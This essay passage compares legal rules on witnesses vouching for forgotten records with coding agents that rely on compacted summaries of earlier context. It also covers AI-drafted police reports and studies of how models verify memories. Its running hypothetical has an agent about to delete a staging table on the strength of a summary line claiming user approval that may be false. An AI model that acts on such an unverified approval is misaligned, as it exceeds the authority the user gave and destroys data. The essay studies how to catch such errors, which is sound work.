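Lawyers have faced the same problem with handwritten copies. In *Maxwell's Executors v. Wilkinson*, which White cited in *Putnam*, a witness testified that he had filed a protest. He relied on an ink memorandum that he had written twenty months after the event, working from a pencil memorandum and probably other notes. The earlier papers no longer existed, and nobody had proved what they contained. The witness could say only that he had signed the ink version and that he never signed a statement unless it was true. The Supreme Court required such a paper to have been written at the time of the event or shortly afterwards.

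A second or third summary is like the ink memorandum. The agent may have written it a minute ago, with its source fully in view, but that source was another summary. An engineer can't tell from the newest summary's timestamp how many versions separate it from the user's message. She needs to know whether the line about staging came from the message or from an earlier paraphrase.

The strictest remedy is to write every new summary from the original transcript. *Context Compaction Theory* explains that agents carry the compacted version forward because of cost, and a very long transcript may no longer fit in the window. A less demanding remedy is to leave the user's messages unchanged and shorten only the rest, since a coding transcript is usually mostly tool output. According to Salle and colleagues, Lindenbauer and others (2025) found that an agent solved as many programming problems when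 the software blanked out old tool outputs as when a model summarised them. Both methods left the original task prompt in the context, so the agent could not lose its rules.

Saving the transcript to a file has worked less well. Salle and colleagues did this and told the agent where to find the file, but task scores did not improve. On one benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. That benchmark measured how well agents reproduced research papers, not whether they followed a user's restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about approvals. Still, a saved original can correct a summary only if the agent opens it.

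## Who can vouch for a record its writer has forgotten

The woman with the envelope has forgotten the plate number, but she can still vouch for it because she remembers finding a pen and copying the number carefully. If a head injury a few months later made her forget writing it too, she would recognise her handwriting but know nothing else about the envelope. Judges disagree about whether she could then say enough to vouch for the number. An agent is in much the same position after compaction, because it has the summary but no memory of writing it.

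### A witness who never signed anything untrue

An appeals court in New York considered a very similar case in *Hodas v. Davis* (1922). A locomotive had hit David Hodas's car at a crossing, and he sued for his injuries, claiming the train had not given sufficient warning. The jury found for the defence. One defence witness, William Meddaugh, had been playing ball nearby when the collision happened. About six months later, an accident damaged his memory. At the trial he remembered the wrecked car, the man lying near it and the train standing at the crossing, but nothing about a whistle.

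The defence showed Meddaugh a written statement with his signature. It described one long blast before the train reached the curve, four more as it came round, and the ringing of the crossing bell. He recognised the signature but did not remember making or signing the statement, or any of the facts in it. He declined to testify that he had known those facts to be true at the time. The lawyer then asked whether, before his injury, he had ever signed a paper that did not contain true facts within his own knowledge. He answered "No", and the trial judge admitted the statement.

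Kellogg, writing for the appeals court, held that the judge should have excluded it. One treatise, by Chamberlayne, required a witness to know, when testifying, that the record was correct when he made it, and Meddaugh clearly failed that test. But New York's highest court had accepted less, allowing records from witnesses who had "no doubt" of their accuracy and from one who had meant to write correctly and believed that he had. In two cases the witnesses had testified outright that their records were correct. Kellogg pointed out that they were stating a present belief rather than knowledge, because "no one can testify from memory to the correctness of unremembered facts".

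He also recognised witnesses who remember having known that the record was true. The woman is one of them if she remembers checking the number. Even then, she remembers only her earlier confidence, so she has to infer that the number is right.

Meddaugh could offer neither kind of assurance. His answer may have given him a good reason to believe the statement, but he never testified that he believed it, and Kellogg would not infer that he did. Kellogg wrote that belief in a paper one has signed comes from causes "known and unknown". He called it an "instinctive conviction" and thought its value lay in being instinctive, so nobody else could supply it by reasoning about what the witness ought to believe.

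The verdict stood anyway. Nobody disputed that the bell had rung, and ten witnesses had heard a whistle, including seven who did not work for the defendant. Three witnesses besides Hodas had heard no whistle, but one of them had not been listening and another was indoors.

Kellogg would probably have admitted the statement if the lawyer had asked Meddaugh whether he believed it and he had said yes. That answer probably would not have helped the jury much, since Meddaugh would have been reasoning from a fact they already had, that he signed only true statements. That fact was itself uncertain, because he could not remember signing this one. The US Supreme Court had refused to admit a paper in *Maxwell's Executors v. Wilkinson* despite a similar assurance, although that witness had also waited twenty months to write it.

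### Habit and having no doubt

Wigmore was easier to satisfy. In a passage that Kellogg quoted, he wrote that the best witness remembers being aware, when she made or saw the record, that it was correct. Others rely on a habit, a course of business, a check mark in the margin, or merely recognizing their handwriting as genuine. Wigmore considered their certainty "of a lower quality, though still satisfactory for most practical purposes". He reported general agreement that a usual habit or course of business was enough.

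Wigmore and Kellogg disagreed less than it seems. Wigmore was describing what a witness's certainty can rest on, and Kellogg objected that Meddaugh had not expressed any certainty. Still, if habit is a good enough reason to be certain that a record is correct, it is hard to see why the witness must also say that he is certain. When a clerk testifies that he always checks the figures before he initials a page, jurors can judge for themselves how likely the page is to be right.

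In *Maugham v Hubbard* (1828), which came before the Court of King's Bench, an English witness vouched for a payment he had forgotten. The plaintiff wanted to recover £20 he had paid to the witness, who later went bankrupt. Lawyers showed the witness an entry for the payment in the plaintiff's cash-book, with the witness's own initials beside it. He testified that he knew nothing "but by the book", but that, seeing his initials, he had no doubt he had received the money. The page lacked the tax stamp a receipt needed, so it could not itself prove the payment. Lord Tenterden, the trial judge, let the witness use it to refresh his memory and treated his lack of doubt as sufficient evidence.

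The full court upheld this ruling. According to Woods, the judges in *Hall v. Ray* (1846) reasoned that a man who says he has no doubt of a fact is in effect saying that he knows or remembers it. They compared him to someone who witnessed a deed years ago and now recognises only his signature.

But the book had not refreshed the witness's memory. Parker, a New Hampshire judge, observed in *Haven v. Wendell* (1840) that nobody would have argued about a stamp if the book had merely jogged his memory. Parker still approved of the result, because he thought a note made when the witness was much less likely to be mistaken was better evidence than a recollection years later. He also thought a strict rule would penalise honesty, because after reading the same note, one witness will come to imagine that he remembers the facts and will swear to them, while a more scrupulous one will say only that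 he has no doubt.

Courts rejected some witnesses who relied on documents. Parker described a deputy sheriff who had written a letter about an offer to settle a debt. The letter was lost, and the deputy thought it had probably contained the offer. The court refused his evidence because a witness who can't remember must be sure that he would not have written the statement unless it was true. In *Hall v. Ray*, James Thom stated several facts without qualification, then added that he had learned them all from a bank's books, which nobody had brought to court. Woods ordered a new trial. An agent does what Thom did when it reports an approval as plain fact but its only source is a summary that no one else has read.

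In England and Wales, section 120 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* now requires a witness to indicate that "to the best of his belief" he made the earlier statement and it is true. The statement must also meet one of three conditions. The first covers statements that identify or describe a person, object or place. The second closely matches recorded recollection, since it requires that the witness made the statement while the matter was fresh in his memory and has since forgotten it. The third covers complaints by victims.

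The government's explanatory note to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* gives a car registration number as an example under the first condition. An English court could therefore admit the woman's envelope without asking how soon she wrote on it. In *Regina v Chinn* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that this route covers only the parts of a statement that identify or describe something. According to the explanatory note, a witness's reliance on a document for forgotten details should affect the weight of the evidence, not whether the court hears it.

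Meddaugh's signature would have given him reason to believe he had made his statement. He would still have had to indicate that he believed it was true, and Kellogg found no such indication.

### Courts that do without the witness's word

Some American courts no longer require the witness to testify about the record's accuracy. *State v. Alvarado* (Ellington, 1998) concerned a murder on a footbridge in Seattle. Eight days afterwards, Louis Lopez told the police on tape that he had seen two men attack Reynaldo Capetillo. At the trial, Lopez remembered nothing of the incident. He testified that he had been confused about the statement and that everybody had been telling him "bits and pieces", so he could not say whether the statement was true.

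The defence lawyers had not objected to the tapes, and their clients argued on appeal that this was incompetent. Ellington disagreed, because the tapes met the rule without Lopez's assurance. Washington's version of the rule required someone to show that the record was accurate but did not specify how. It also applied whether or not the declarant was available, so its drafters can't have expected her always to testify, let alone vouch. Ellington listed four things for a judge to consider:

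1. whether the witness disavows the record
2. whether she affirmed its accuracy when she made it
3. whether the method of recording was reliable
4. whether anything else shows that the statement can be trusted.

Lopez had said on the tape that everything in it was "true and correct", and nobody claimed the tapes misreported him. Physical evidence, other witnesses and one defendant's confession supported parts of his account. He had denied knowing anything in an earlier statement, but explained that he had been afraid.

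The ruling is weakest on the first factor. Ellington found that Lopez had never disavowed the statements, but Lopez couldn't tell whether they were true, because other people had been feeding him details. That is a reason to doubt that he was describing what he saw. The corroboration probably justified the result, but it would have done so whatever Lopez said.

Ellington relied partly on *State v. Marcy* (1996), a Vermont case in which the court admitted an assault victim's statement even though she could not vouch for it because she had been taking medication when she gave it. The North Carolina court in *State v. Wilson* excluded a recording on similar facts. The UNC School of Government guide distinguishes a witness who disputes the contents of a record from one who has merely forgotten the events. Oddly, this means a witness who has forgotten everything does less harm to her record than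 one who remembers enough to doubt it. Appelwick (2003) applied the *Alvarado* test to Michelle Derouin, who denied any knowledge of an alleged incident with her husband or of the statement she had given the police that evening. The appeal court found enough signs of accuracy to admit the statement.

Indiana continued to require vouching, even in a death penalty case. A jury had convicted Wayne Kubsch of killing his wife, her former husband and their son Aaron on a Friday in 1998. The prosecution placed the killings before 2:51 p.m. Four days after the killings, a nine-year-old neighbour, Mandy Buck, told a detective on video that she had seen Aaron and his father after 3:30 that Friday. At the trial she was 16 and remembered neither the afternoon nor the interview. The state's supreme court held that the video was inadmissible because she could not vouch for it.

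Wood (2016), in *Wayne D. Kubsch v. Ron Neal*, accepted this as a correct statement of Indiana law. But the federal appeals court held that the Constitution overrode the rule, because the video was reliable and the strongest evidence for the only defence of a man facing execution. Wood considered each of the hearsay dangers, noting that Mandy lived across the street from Aaron and spoke while her memory was fresh. Her mother gave a matching account, the video preserved their exact words, and nobody accused them of lying. Wood thought the video missed the exception "by just a hair", because it lacked only Mandy's recollection of the interview.

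A panel of the same court had decided the other way a year earlier. *State court’s exclusion, on hearsay grounds, of exculpatory evidence didn’t violate right* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2015) reported that the panel considered the statement uncorroborated on critical points and thought a girl who had forgotten making it would be difficult to cross-examine.

Neither ruling gives much reason to value vouching. The prosecution's real objection was that mother and daughter had described Thursday, not Friday, which is what the girl's grandfather told the detective a few days after the interview. Even if Mandy had remembered the interview and sworn that she told the truth, she could still have been wrong about the day. Her school's record of a field trip that weekend, or the bank's record of her mother's pay cheque, would have been much better evidence of the day.

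### The agent under each standard

Suppose the coding agent has only its summary, which includes the line "the user approved deleting the staging table". An engineer asks whether the line is correct.

| Standard | What someone must show | The agent with only its summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chamberlayne's test | The witness knows now that the record was correct | Fails, because it no longer has the user's message |
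| *Hodas* | The witness believes the record, or remembers having known it was true | Can state a belief, but the belief rests on the summary |
| Wigmore's test | The witness is certain because of a habit or regular practice | Can't remember its practice, though an engineer can study it |
| Section 120 | The witness believes that he made the statement and that it is true | Can state both, relying on a label for the first |
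| *Alvarado* | The circumstances show that the record is accurate | May pass without giving any assurance |
| Indiana's rule in *Kubsch* | The witness vouches for the statement | Fails if it has to remember making the summary |

The agent would probably answer yes, in words that would satisfy both *Hodas* and section 120. But Kellogg valued a witness's belief because it might draw on more than she could explain. The woman has known herself all her life and may sense that she would never have written down a number she was unsure of. The agent's answer depends on its weights, its instructions and the text in its context. If the summary is the only trace of the user's message in that text, the agent has little reason to hesitate over a false but plausible line.

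An engineer can test whether the agent's belief in a summary is evidence that the summary is accurate. She gives the agent accurate and altered summaries, without the transcripts, and records how often it says it believes each kind. If it accepts both equally often, its belief is no evidence of accuracy. If it accepts altered summaries less often, perhaps because some alterations make them inconsistent, its belief is some evidence, and her results show how strong. In both cases, someone deciding whether to rely on a summary would learn more from her results than from the agent's assurance.

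The first *Alvarado* factor is almost useless here because an agent with no memory of the user's message can't disavow a line about it, so its silence is not a sign of accuracy. The third and fourth factors are more useful because they concern the process and the surrounding evidence. Wood's review of the hearsay dangers also applies, but with a different result, because a summary leaves in place the danger of bad narration that the video removed by preserving the exact words.

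### An accuracy record in place of belief

The engineer could instead offer the accuracy rate of the agent's past summaries, measured against saved transcripts. Kellogg would not accept this as vouching, because the figures might justify a belief in the new summary but are not the writer's own belief. Wigmore would have less reason to object, since a measured rate is better proof of a habit than a clerk's own word that he is careful. Under *Alvarado* the figures would bear directly on whether the method of recording is reliable.

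The permissive view seems right for agents. A witness's belief matters to a jury because it makes the record more likely to be true. Once somebody has measured how often such records are true, the belief adds information only if the witness knows something else about this particular record. People often do, as when a clerk remembers that he had a fever the week he made the entry. An agent rarely has such knowledge after compaction, so replacing its belief with a measured accuracy rate loses very little.

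Swearing to a belief also makes a witness liable for perjury if she lies. Parker noted that a witness who falsely swears to a paper can be convicted as readily as one who falsely claims to remember. An agent faces no such penalty, but the engineer who testifies to the figures does, which is another reason to prefer her evidence.

Her figures have to match what she is vouching for. Suppose that 97% of the individual claims in past summaries were correct and that the new summary makes twenty claims. If errors occur independently, the probability that all twenty are correct is

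0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

Nearly half of such summaries would contain at least one error. A witness who vouches for a record usually vouches for all of it, so a witness vouching for one of these summaries would be right only slightly more than half the time.

The result depends heavily on assuming that errors are independent. At 97% accuracy, a summary of twenty claims contains 0.6 errors on average. If no summary has more than one error, 60% have one and 40% are entirely correct. If the errors are all concentrated in summaries where every claim is wrong, 97% are entirely correct. The engineer can't tell from the accuracy per claim where her agent falls in this range, so she also has to count the error-free summaries.

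For a 95% chance that all twenty independent claims are correct, the agent must get about 99.74% of its claims right. To be 95% confident that the agent is that accurate, the engineer would have to check roughly 1,170 claims without finding an error.

She needs only one line to be right to decide about the staging table, so the relevant rate is the rate per claim, provided that approvals are no harder to summarise than anything else. Even then, an agent that acted on a hundred such lines would act on about three false ones, which may be tolerable for renaming files but probably not for deleting tables.

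### Certifying the summary when the agent writes it

Lopez's assurance on the tape counted in *Alvarado* because he gave it when he could still remember. Software could likewise have the agent or a second model certify each line before compaction, and store the certificate with the summary. This partly answers Kellogg's objection, since the certificate would record a belief that the agent formed while it still had the evidence. But the certificate is also a record that the agent will later forget making, so someone has to measure how often such certificates are right.

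Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested checks of this kind with a method they call DerivAudit. They took 400 memories that language models had written from two collections of long conversations. For each memory, they gathered the passages the writer had cited and up to twelve more from a keyword search of the earlier conversation, with a limit of sixteen in all.

Two model assessors first judged whether each memory was sound by checking whether the passages supported everything that had to be true for it to hold. For example, a memory that someone moved to Boston because of a new job needs evidence of the move, of the job, and that the job was the reason for the move. A third assessor settled disagreements without knowing which assessor had given which answer. Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample. Of the 391 memories with a clear result, the passages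 supported 313 and either contradicted or did not support the other 78.

Liu and Zhao then had three models decide whether to admit each memory. They gave the models either the cited passages alone, those passages and the wider history, or the wider history and a list of the memory's claims. The table shows how many of the 78 unsound memories each model admitted.

| Verifying model | Cited passages only | With wider history | With wider history and list |
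|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66 (84.6%) | 63 (80.8%) | 60 (76.9%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52 (66.7%) | 60 (76.9%) | 46 (59.0%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 65 (83.3%) | 70 (89.7%) | 69 (88.5%) |

The paper's abstract gives the rate of unsupported admissions as 59 to 89%, which matches the last column. This rate is the share of unsound memories that passed the check. The share of admitted memories that were unsound was much lower, because most of the 391 memories were sound to begin with. With the fullest check, Gemma admitted 46 unsound memories and about 294 sound ones, so about 14% of the memories it admitted were unsound. That share was about 17% for Qwen and 18% for Llama, and it would have been 20% with no check.

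A certificate from these models would therefore be weak evidence, but a refusal could be stronger evidence. Under the fullest check, Gemma refused 32 unsound memories and about 19 sound ones, so nearly two-thirds of its refusals were justified. Qwen's refusals were wrong more often than right. Discarding every refused line would remove sound memories too, and removing a sound memory raised the failure rate by 93 to 99 percentage points on questions that depended on it. An engineer could instead replace a refused line with the user's exact words.

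The wider history helped the verifiers recognise sound memories whose citations were incomplete. Gemma accepted 95.5% of these, up from 58.0%. But it also gave the verifiers more material that seemed to fit a false memory. In a separate experiment, Liu and Zhao scattered facts through a conversation and tested memories that combined them in ways the conversation did not support. Qwen caught only 8.6% of the false memories when it judged each one as a whole, and 11.4% with the list. When the researchers replaced the scattered facts with irrelevant text of the same length, Qwen accepted at most about 10% of the same false memories.

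The line about the staging table could mislead a verifier in this way if the verifier found both the user's message and the project-file comment about the owner's approval. Together they seem to support the line, but neither establishes it.

Asking for a more detailed certificate can create the opposite problem. When Liu and Zhao added four statements, all known to be true, to the list for each sound memory, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's hardly changed.

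These results may understate what a certifying agent could do. The conversations were mostly about people's daily lives rather than software, and larger models may check more reliably. An agent that certifies its summary before compaction could also have the whole transcript in its context instead of sixteen passages. Liu and Zhao didn't test that arrangement. A test of it would need to measure how often the agent refuses false lines as well as how often it approves true ones, because an agent that certified everything would approve every true line and every false one too.

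A certificate also applies only to the wording the verifier read. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rewriting and recorded how often a plan or possibility had become definite, or the reverse. Gemma's share rose from 15.8% when it first wrote the memories to 78.1% by the fourth round, although other conditions also changed between rounds.

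## Whether an agent's own summaries are more accurate than another's

Any check on a summary will miss some errors, so it matters whether the working agent or an outside summariser writes the more accurate first version.

The argument for having the working agent write the summary is that it knows what mattered in the work, so it should be less likely to omit or distort a detail such as the user's remark about Fridays. The opposing argument is that if the agent misunderstood something, its summary will repeat the misunderstanding. If the agent decided hours ago that "clean up staging" meant deleting a table, it has since planned around that reading. An outside summariser has no plan that depends on that reading and may notice that the user never mentioned deletion.

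The second argument is weaker than it looks, because independence alone doesn't make an outside model's summaries more accurate. Suppose the agent and an outside model each independently misread 20 of every 100 ambiguous messages, and each message can be misread in only one way. The outside model correctly reads 16 of the 20 messages the agent misread, but misreads 16 that the agent understood, so its summaries are wrong just as often. An engineer gains from its independence only if she compares the two summaries. They will disagree on 32 messages, and if she asks the user about those, only the four that both models misread will go undetected.

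Even that gain depends on the outside model interpreting the transcript independently. If the transcript contains the agent's comment "deletion approved, will do this last", the outside model may simply repeat it. The engineer can hide the agent's comments and reasoning, but then the model may miss why the remark about Fridays mattered.

### Notes compared with recordings

Studies of people who write up their own work give the first argument little support. In *Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews*, Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2000) compared investigators' notes of 20 interviews with alleged victims of child abuse with audiotapes of the interviews. The notes were made at the time and were supposed to be word for word, but they left out 57% of what the investigators had said and 25% of the details the children gave about the incident.

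The notes also linked only 44% of those details to the type of question that had elicited them, and the errors consistently made the questions seem more open than they were. A reader might think a child had volunteered a fact after "tell me what happened" when the investigator had asked about it directly.

The same kind of omission could change the meaning of the user's message about staging. The user typed "yes, clean up staging when you're done" in answer to a question from the agent. If the agent had asked "shall I drop the staging table at the end?", the user probably approved the deletion, but if it had asked "shall I clear out the old test rows?", the user did not. A summary that keeps the user's answer but drops the agent's question omits the best evidence of what the user meant.

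An investigator has to listen, ask questions and write at the same time, which may explain many of the omissions. An agent doesn't have this difficulty, because it stops working while it writes the summary. But divided attention doesn't easily explain why the errors favoured open questions.

Police officers made similar omissions in an experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues (2017), summarised in CONCEPT Professional Training's *Examining the (In)accuracy of Police Reporting and Interrogation*. Sixteen officers, with an average of 16 years' experience, each examined a staged theft, interrogated two innocent suspects and wrote a report. The researchers secretly recorded the interrogations. In their reports, the officers understated how often they had used four tactics: confronting the suspects, exaggerating the seriousness of the suspects' situation, hinting at leniency and citing evidence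 that didn't exist.

The omissions affected readers' judgments. The researchers gave 96 students a summary of the case and then a report, a transcript or an audiotape of one interrogation. Compared with students who read a transcript, those who read a report were more likely to judge an innocent suspect guilty and thought the officers had applied less pressure. The task was short and little depended on it, so officers might be more careful, or less careful, when they report a real interrogation.

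In both studies the writers were especially poor at recording their own part in the conversation. Someone who knows what mattered to the investigation may not think her own questions mattered. Ulric Neisser found a different distortion when he compared John Dean's testimony about Watergate with President Nixon's tapes. Dean was right that there had been a cover-up but often wrong about specifics, and he overestimated his own role. He relied on memory rather than notes, so his errors are less relevant to an agent that still has the transcript.

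Neither Lamb's study nor Kassin's compared the worker's notes with an outsider's notes of the same conversation. They show that self-written records can be poor, but an outsider's might be worse. In 2000, Washington State included a separate note-taker in a test of ways to document interviews about child sexual abuse. According to the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, social workers in one office worked in pairs, where one asked questions and the other took near-verbatim notes. A second office used videotape and a third used audiotape. Because each method was used in only one office, differences between the results could reflect the offices as much as the methods.

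### How software drafts a police report

Police departments now use language models to draft reports that officers correct and sign. These reports are the clearest legal example of a witness adopting a record that the witness did not write. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, an officer can supply the facts by typing them, answering the software's questions aloud, or uploading a body camera recording.

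The last method requires the least from the officer. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 524* (2025), described how it works in two products, Axon's Draft One and Truleo:

1. The officer selects a type of incident, such as a traffic violation, and links the recording.
2. The software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. It does not use the pictures, so departments encourage officers to describe aloud what they see.
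3. The draft contains bracketed gaps for details that the audio didn't supply.
4. The officer fills in the gaps, edits the text and signs the report.

A sample in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* describes a driver stopped for speeding near a school. Written in the first person, it recounts the officer explaining the reason for the stop and the driver saying he had not known the speed limit. It then leaves a gap for how the officer measured the speed. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, officers can quickly delete these gaps instead of filling them in.

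The ACLU (2024) warned that mistakes in transcribing unclear audio may compound the mistakes of the model that writes the narrative. In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the draft police report stated that the officer had turned into a frog, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). An officer would notice that error before signing the report, but might miss a more plausible one introduced by other background audio.

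A model can also fill a gap with a plausible guess. In Carnegie Mellon University tests described in the Federation of American Scientists memo, the input stated that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason, and the model wrote that the victim had refused to go. A summariser that turns "clean up staging" into approval to delete a table makes the same kind of mistake.

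Some newer systems analyse the video as well. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four of these systems on 27 published recordings from British police cameras, 118 minutes in all. The system that did best on most measures attributed 27.7% of the utterances to the wrong speaker, and 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording. The researchers chose the recordings as a stress test, with many severe incidents and few routine ones, and police have not used this system.

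Attributing words to the wrong speaker would also be a serious error in an agent's summary, for example if it credited the user with the comment in the project file. But an agent's software normally labels the user's messages, which makes them easier to attribute correctly than voices on a street.

### What an officer can adopt

An officer who reviews a draft the same day can probably adopt most of it, because he was there and still remembers what happened, but the draft may contain things he never noticed. Sergeant Gilbert of the Oklahoma City police told a reporter that Draft One had produced a completely accurate report of a search in eight seconds. The report included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which Gilbert didn't remember hearing (Fortune, 2024).

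Gilbert offered this as praise, but he could not adopt that line from memory. The recording could prove what his colleague said, but the prosecution would need the colleague or someone else who saw the car to prove its colour. The signed report hides this difference because it presents every line as the officer's own account.

| Line in the report | Source | Can the officer adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
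| How he measured the driver's speed | The officer fills the gap | Yes, because he did it himself |
| The driver said he did not know the speed limit | The audio | Yes, if he remembers hearing it |
| The colour of the suspects' car | A colleague's remark on the audio | No, if he neither saw the car nor remembers the remark |
| The victim refused to go to hospital | The model's guess | No, if he knows only that the victim did not go |

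The same problem affects transcripts. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) discusses an AI tool for transcribing calls that police in Hertfordshire, England, tried and then stopped using. The paper argues that officers are unlikely to correct the transcript's mistakes because they won't remember the whole conversation and checking it against the audio takes a long time.

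Officers may miss errors even when they are looking for them. The Carnegie Mellon researchers asked experienced officers to correct reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI-written text and were taking part in a university exercise, so officers with that training who are working on a real case may do better.

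An agent checking an outside summary is better placed than Gilbert if it still has the transcript, because it can search for the colour of the car instead of trying to remember it. But it might not check carefully. Axon has a product for police that inserts deliberate errors into drafts to see whether officers correct them. An engineer could easily copy this by planting a few false approvals in draft summaries and counting how many the agent catches. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, because an agent that catches an absurd error, such as an officer turning into a frog, may still miss a plausible one, such as a victim who "refused" an ambulance.

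Some legal scholars think something is lost even if the officer catches every error. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, by the law professor Andrew Ferguson, examines how the software's prompts and the way it fills gaps could shape the final report. A review in Jotwell describes his argument that the work of authorship matters because an officer who writes the first version takes responsibility for it. The reviewer points out that officers already reuse so much standard wording that their reports of similar incidents sound alike. An officer who changes the names and dates in last month's report has done little of the work Ferguson values, and an agent that fills in a default summary template may not have done much of it either.

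### California's rule on drafts

California passed a law on these reports, Senate Bill 524, in October 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 524*, 2025). Now *Penal Code section 13663*, it requires police agencies to have a policy that every report written wholly or partly by AI must name the program and disclose its use. The officer must sign to verify that he reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct". The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the software and which recordings it drew on.

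The law also provides that only the signed report, not a draft, can be an officer's statement. This matches the rule on adoption, since nobody has accepted the text until the officer signs it. It also protects the officer, because a lawyer presumably can't treat an error the officer removed from the draft as something the officer once said.

Signing is a weak form of adoption, however, as the North Carolina case of the unread statement showed. California requires the officer to declare that he reviewed the report, but an officer in a hurry can sign that declaration without reviewing the report. He also cannot verify from memory that the colour of the car is correct.

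The rule about keeping the first draft does more to solve this problem, because a lawyer can compare the draft with the final report and see what the officer changed. If the officer corrected the order of events and removed a false remark, he evidently read those parts. If he changed nothing, either the draft was good or he didn't read it, and the lawyer can check the draft against the recording to find out which.

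An agent's software could keep the same materials: the first summary, the corrected version, the name of the model that wrote each, and the transcript both summarize. The transcript is the most valuable of these. California's section requires the audit trail to identify the recordings but does not itself require the agency to keep them.

### Accuracy and the officer's memory

Two blind studies have compared AI-assisted reports with reports that officers wrote alone. In Axon's own study, 24 experts rated 59 reports of each kind on a scale of one to five. The AI-assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). The two kinds scored about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon did not ask the experts to rate accuracy.

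The ACLU, which opposes using AI to write police reports, describes an independent study in which researchers including the criminologist Ian Adams gave 80 reports to 92 senior officers who approve reports as part of their jobs. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports, and the reviewers could not tell which ones. Their overall ratings showed no reliable difference, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

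This is modest evidence. The reviewers rated five qualities, and the result for accuracy had a p-value of 0.038. If the five ratings were independent and the two kinds of report were really equal, the chance that at least one rating would reach that level is

1 − 0.962⁵ ≈ 0.18.

The ratings were probably related, which would make the chance smaller. Also, the reviewers were judging how accurate the reports seemed, and a false report can seem accurate. Still, the two studies together give reason not to judge summaries by how well they read.

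A draft can also change the memory that an officer would use to check it. In *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception*, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. The next day they read an AI-generated report, which was accurate for some and contained false details for others. The false details made readers' memories of the incident less accurate. Two safeguards, actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage, largely prevented this. The group's later poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), calls the protection partial.

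The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there might be less likely to adopt the false details. But if his memory changes in the same way, he may read a false line, come to remember it, and then sincerely confirm it. He could avoid this by writing down what he remembers before he opens the draft.

An agent's transcript is safer than an officer's memory in this respect, because reading a false summary doesn't change the user's message in the transcript. The summary may still affect how the agent interprets that message, so an engineer could have the agent list the approvals it finds in the transcript before it reads the summary.

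### Models that read each other's memory

Fewer studies have asked whether language models do better with their own records. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this question with a system called SoMem. A model reads a long conversation and organises what it learns into linked documents by topic. Each statement has a footnote pointing to the original messages. The software rejects an edit if a link leads nowhere, but it can't verify that the cited message supports the statement.

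Three models each built a memory from the same conversations. Those three and a fourth, Qwen 3.8 Flash, then used each memory to answer 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a test of memory over conversations that span many sessions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with each model's score on its own memory in bold.

| Model answering | Memory by GPT-5.6 Luna | Memory by Gemini 3 Flash | Memory by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
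|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | **92.34** | 91.95 | 92.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.79 | **91.17** | 92.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.18 | 93.12 | **92.73** |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 93.25 | 91.23 | 90.13 |

GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest with its own memory, but Gemini and DeepSeek scored lowest with theirs. The three models averaged 92.08% with their own memories and 92.65% with another model's. Both averages weight each model equally as a reader and as a writer, so differences in general reading or writing ability don't bias the comparison.

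The gap of 0.57 percentage points is too small to show that models do better with other models' records. Each figure comes from a single run, and in a related test Fu and colleagues could not distinguish changes of up to 1.3 points from chance. Only Gemini's shortfall of about 1.6 points, or 25 questions, might be more than noise. Still, the results make a large advantage for self-written memory unlikely on this task. Which model writes the memory seems to matter more than whether the same model reads it, since Qwen, which wrote none of the memories, scored three points higher with GPT-5.6 Luna's than with DeepSeek's.

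SoMem also let the answering models open the original messages, so they could work around a bad summary. When Fu and colleagues tested this with another model, GPT-6 Luna, it answered 88.96% of the questions with the full system, 86.04% with the original messages but no topic documents, and 80.32% with the topic documents but no original messages. Since the model could score 86% without reading the topic documents, its accuracy didn't depend heavily on who wrote them. An agent that has only its summary would depend much more on the writer.

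Most importantly, none of the three models had done the work it was recording. Each read a conversation between other parties, so none had the knowledge that a worker is supposed to have. The experiment therefore tests whether a model understands its own phrasing best, and the results suggest that it gains little or nothing from reading its own words. The experiment leaves open whether an agent that did the work is better at choosing what to write down.

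The compaction tests by Salle and colleagues are closer to real work, but the agents in them continued from their own summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex left out most of the rules it had been given, so doing the work did not ensure that it recorded them. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted far fewer rules and might have kept more of them if it had summarised GPT-5.3-Codex's transcript, but we can't tell from these results.

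### Useful summaries and true ones

SoMem's scores measure how well a model can use a memory, not whether the memory is true. The note "Staging: as agreed, last" may be accurate but make sense only to an agent that still knows what was agreed. The note "The user approved deleting the staging table" is clear and easy to act on but may be false. An engineer who measures only whether the agent finishes its task will prefer the second note.

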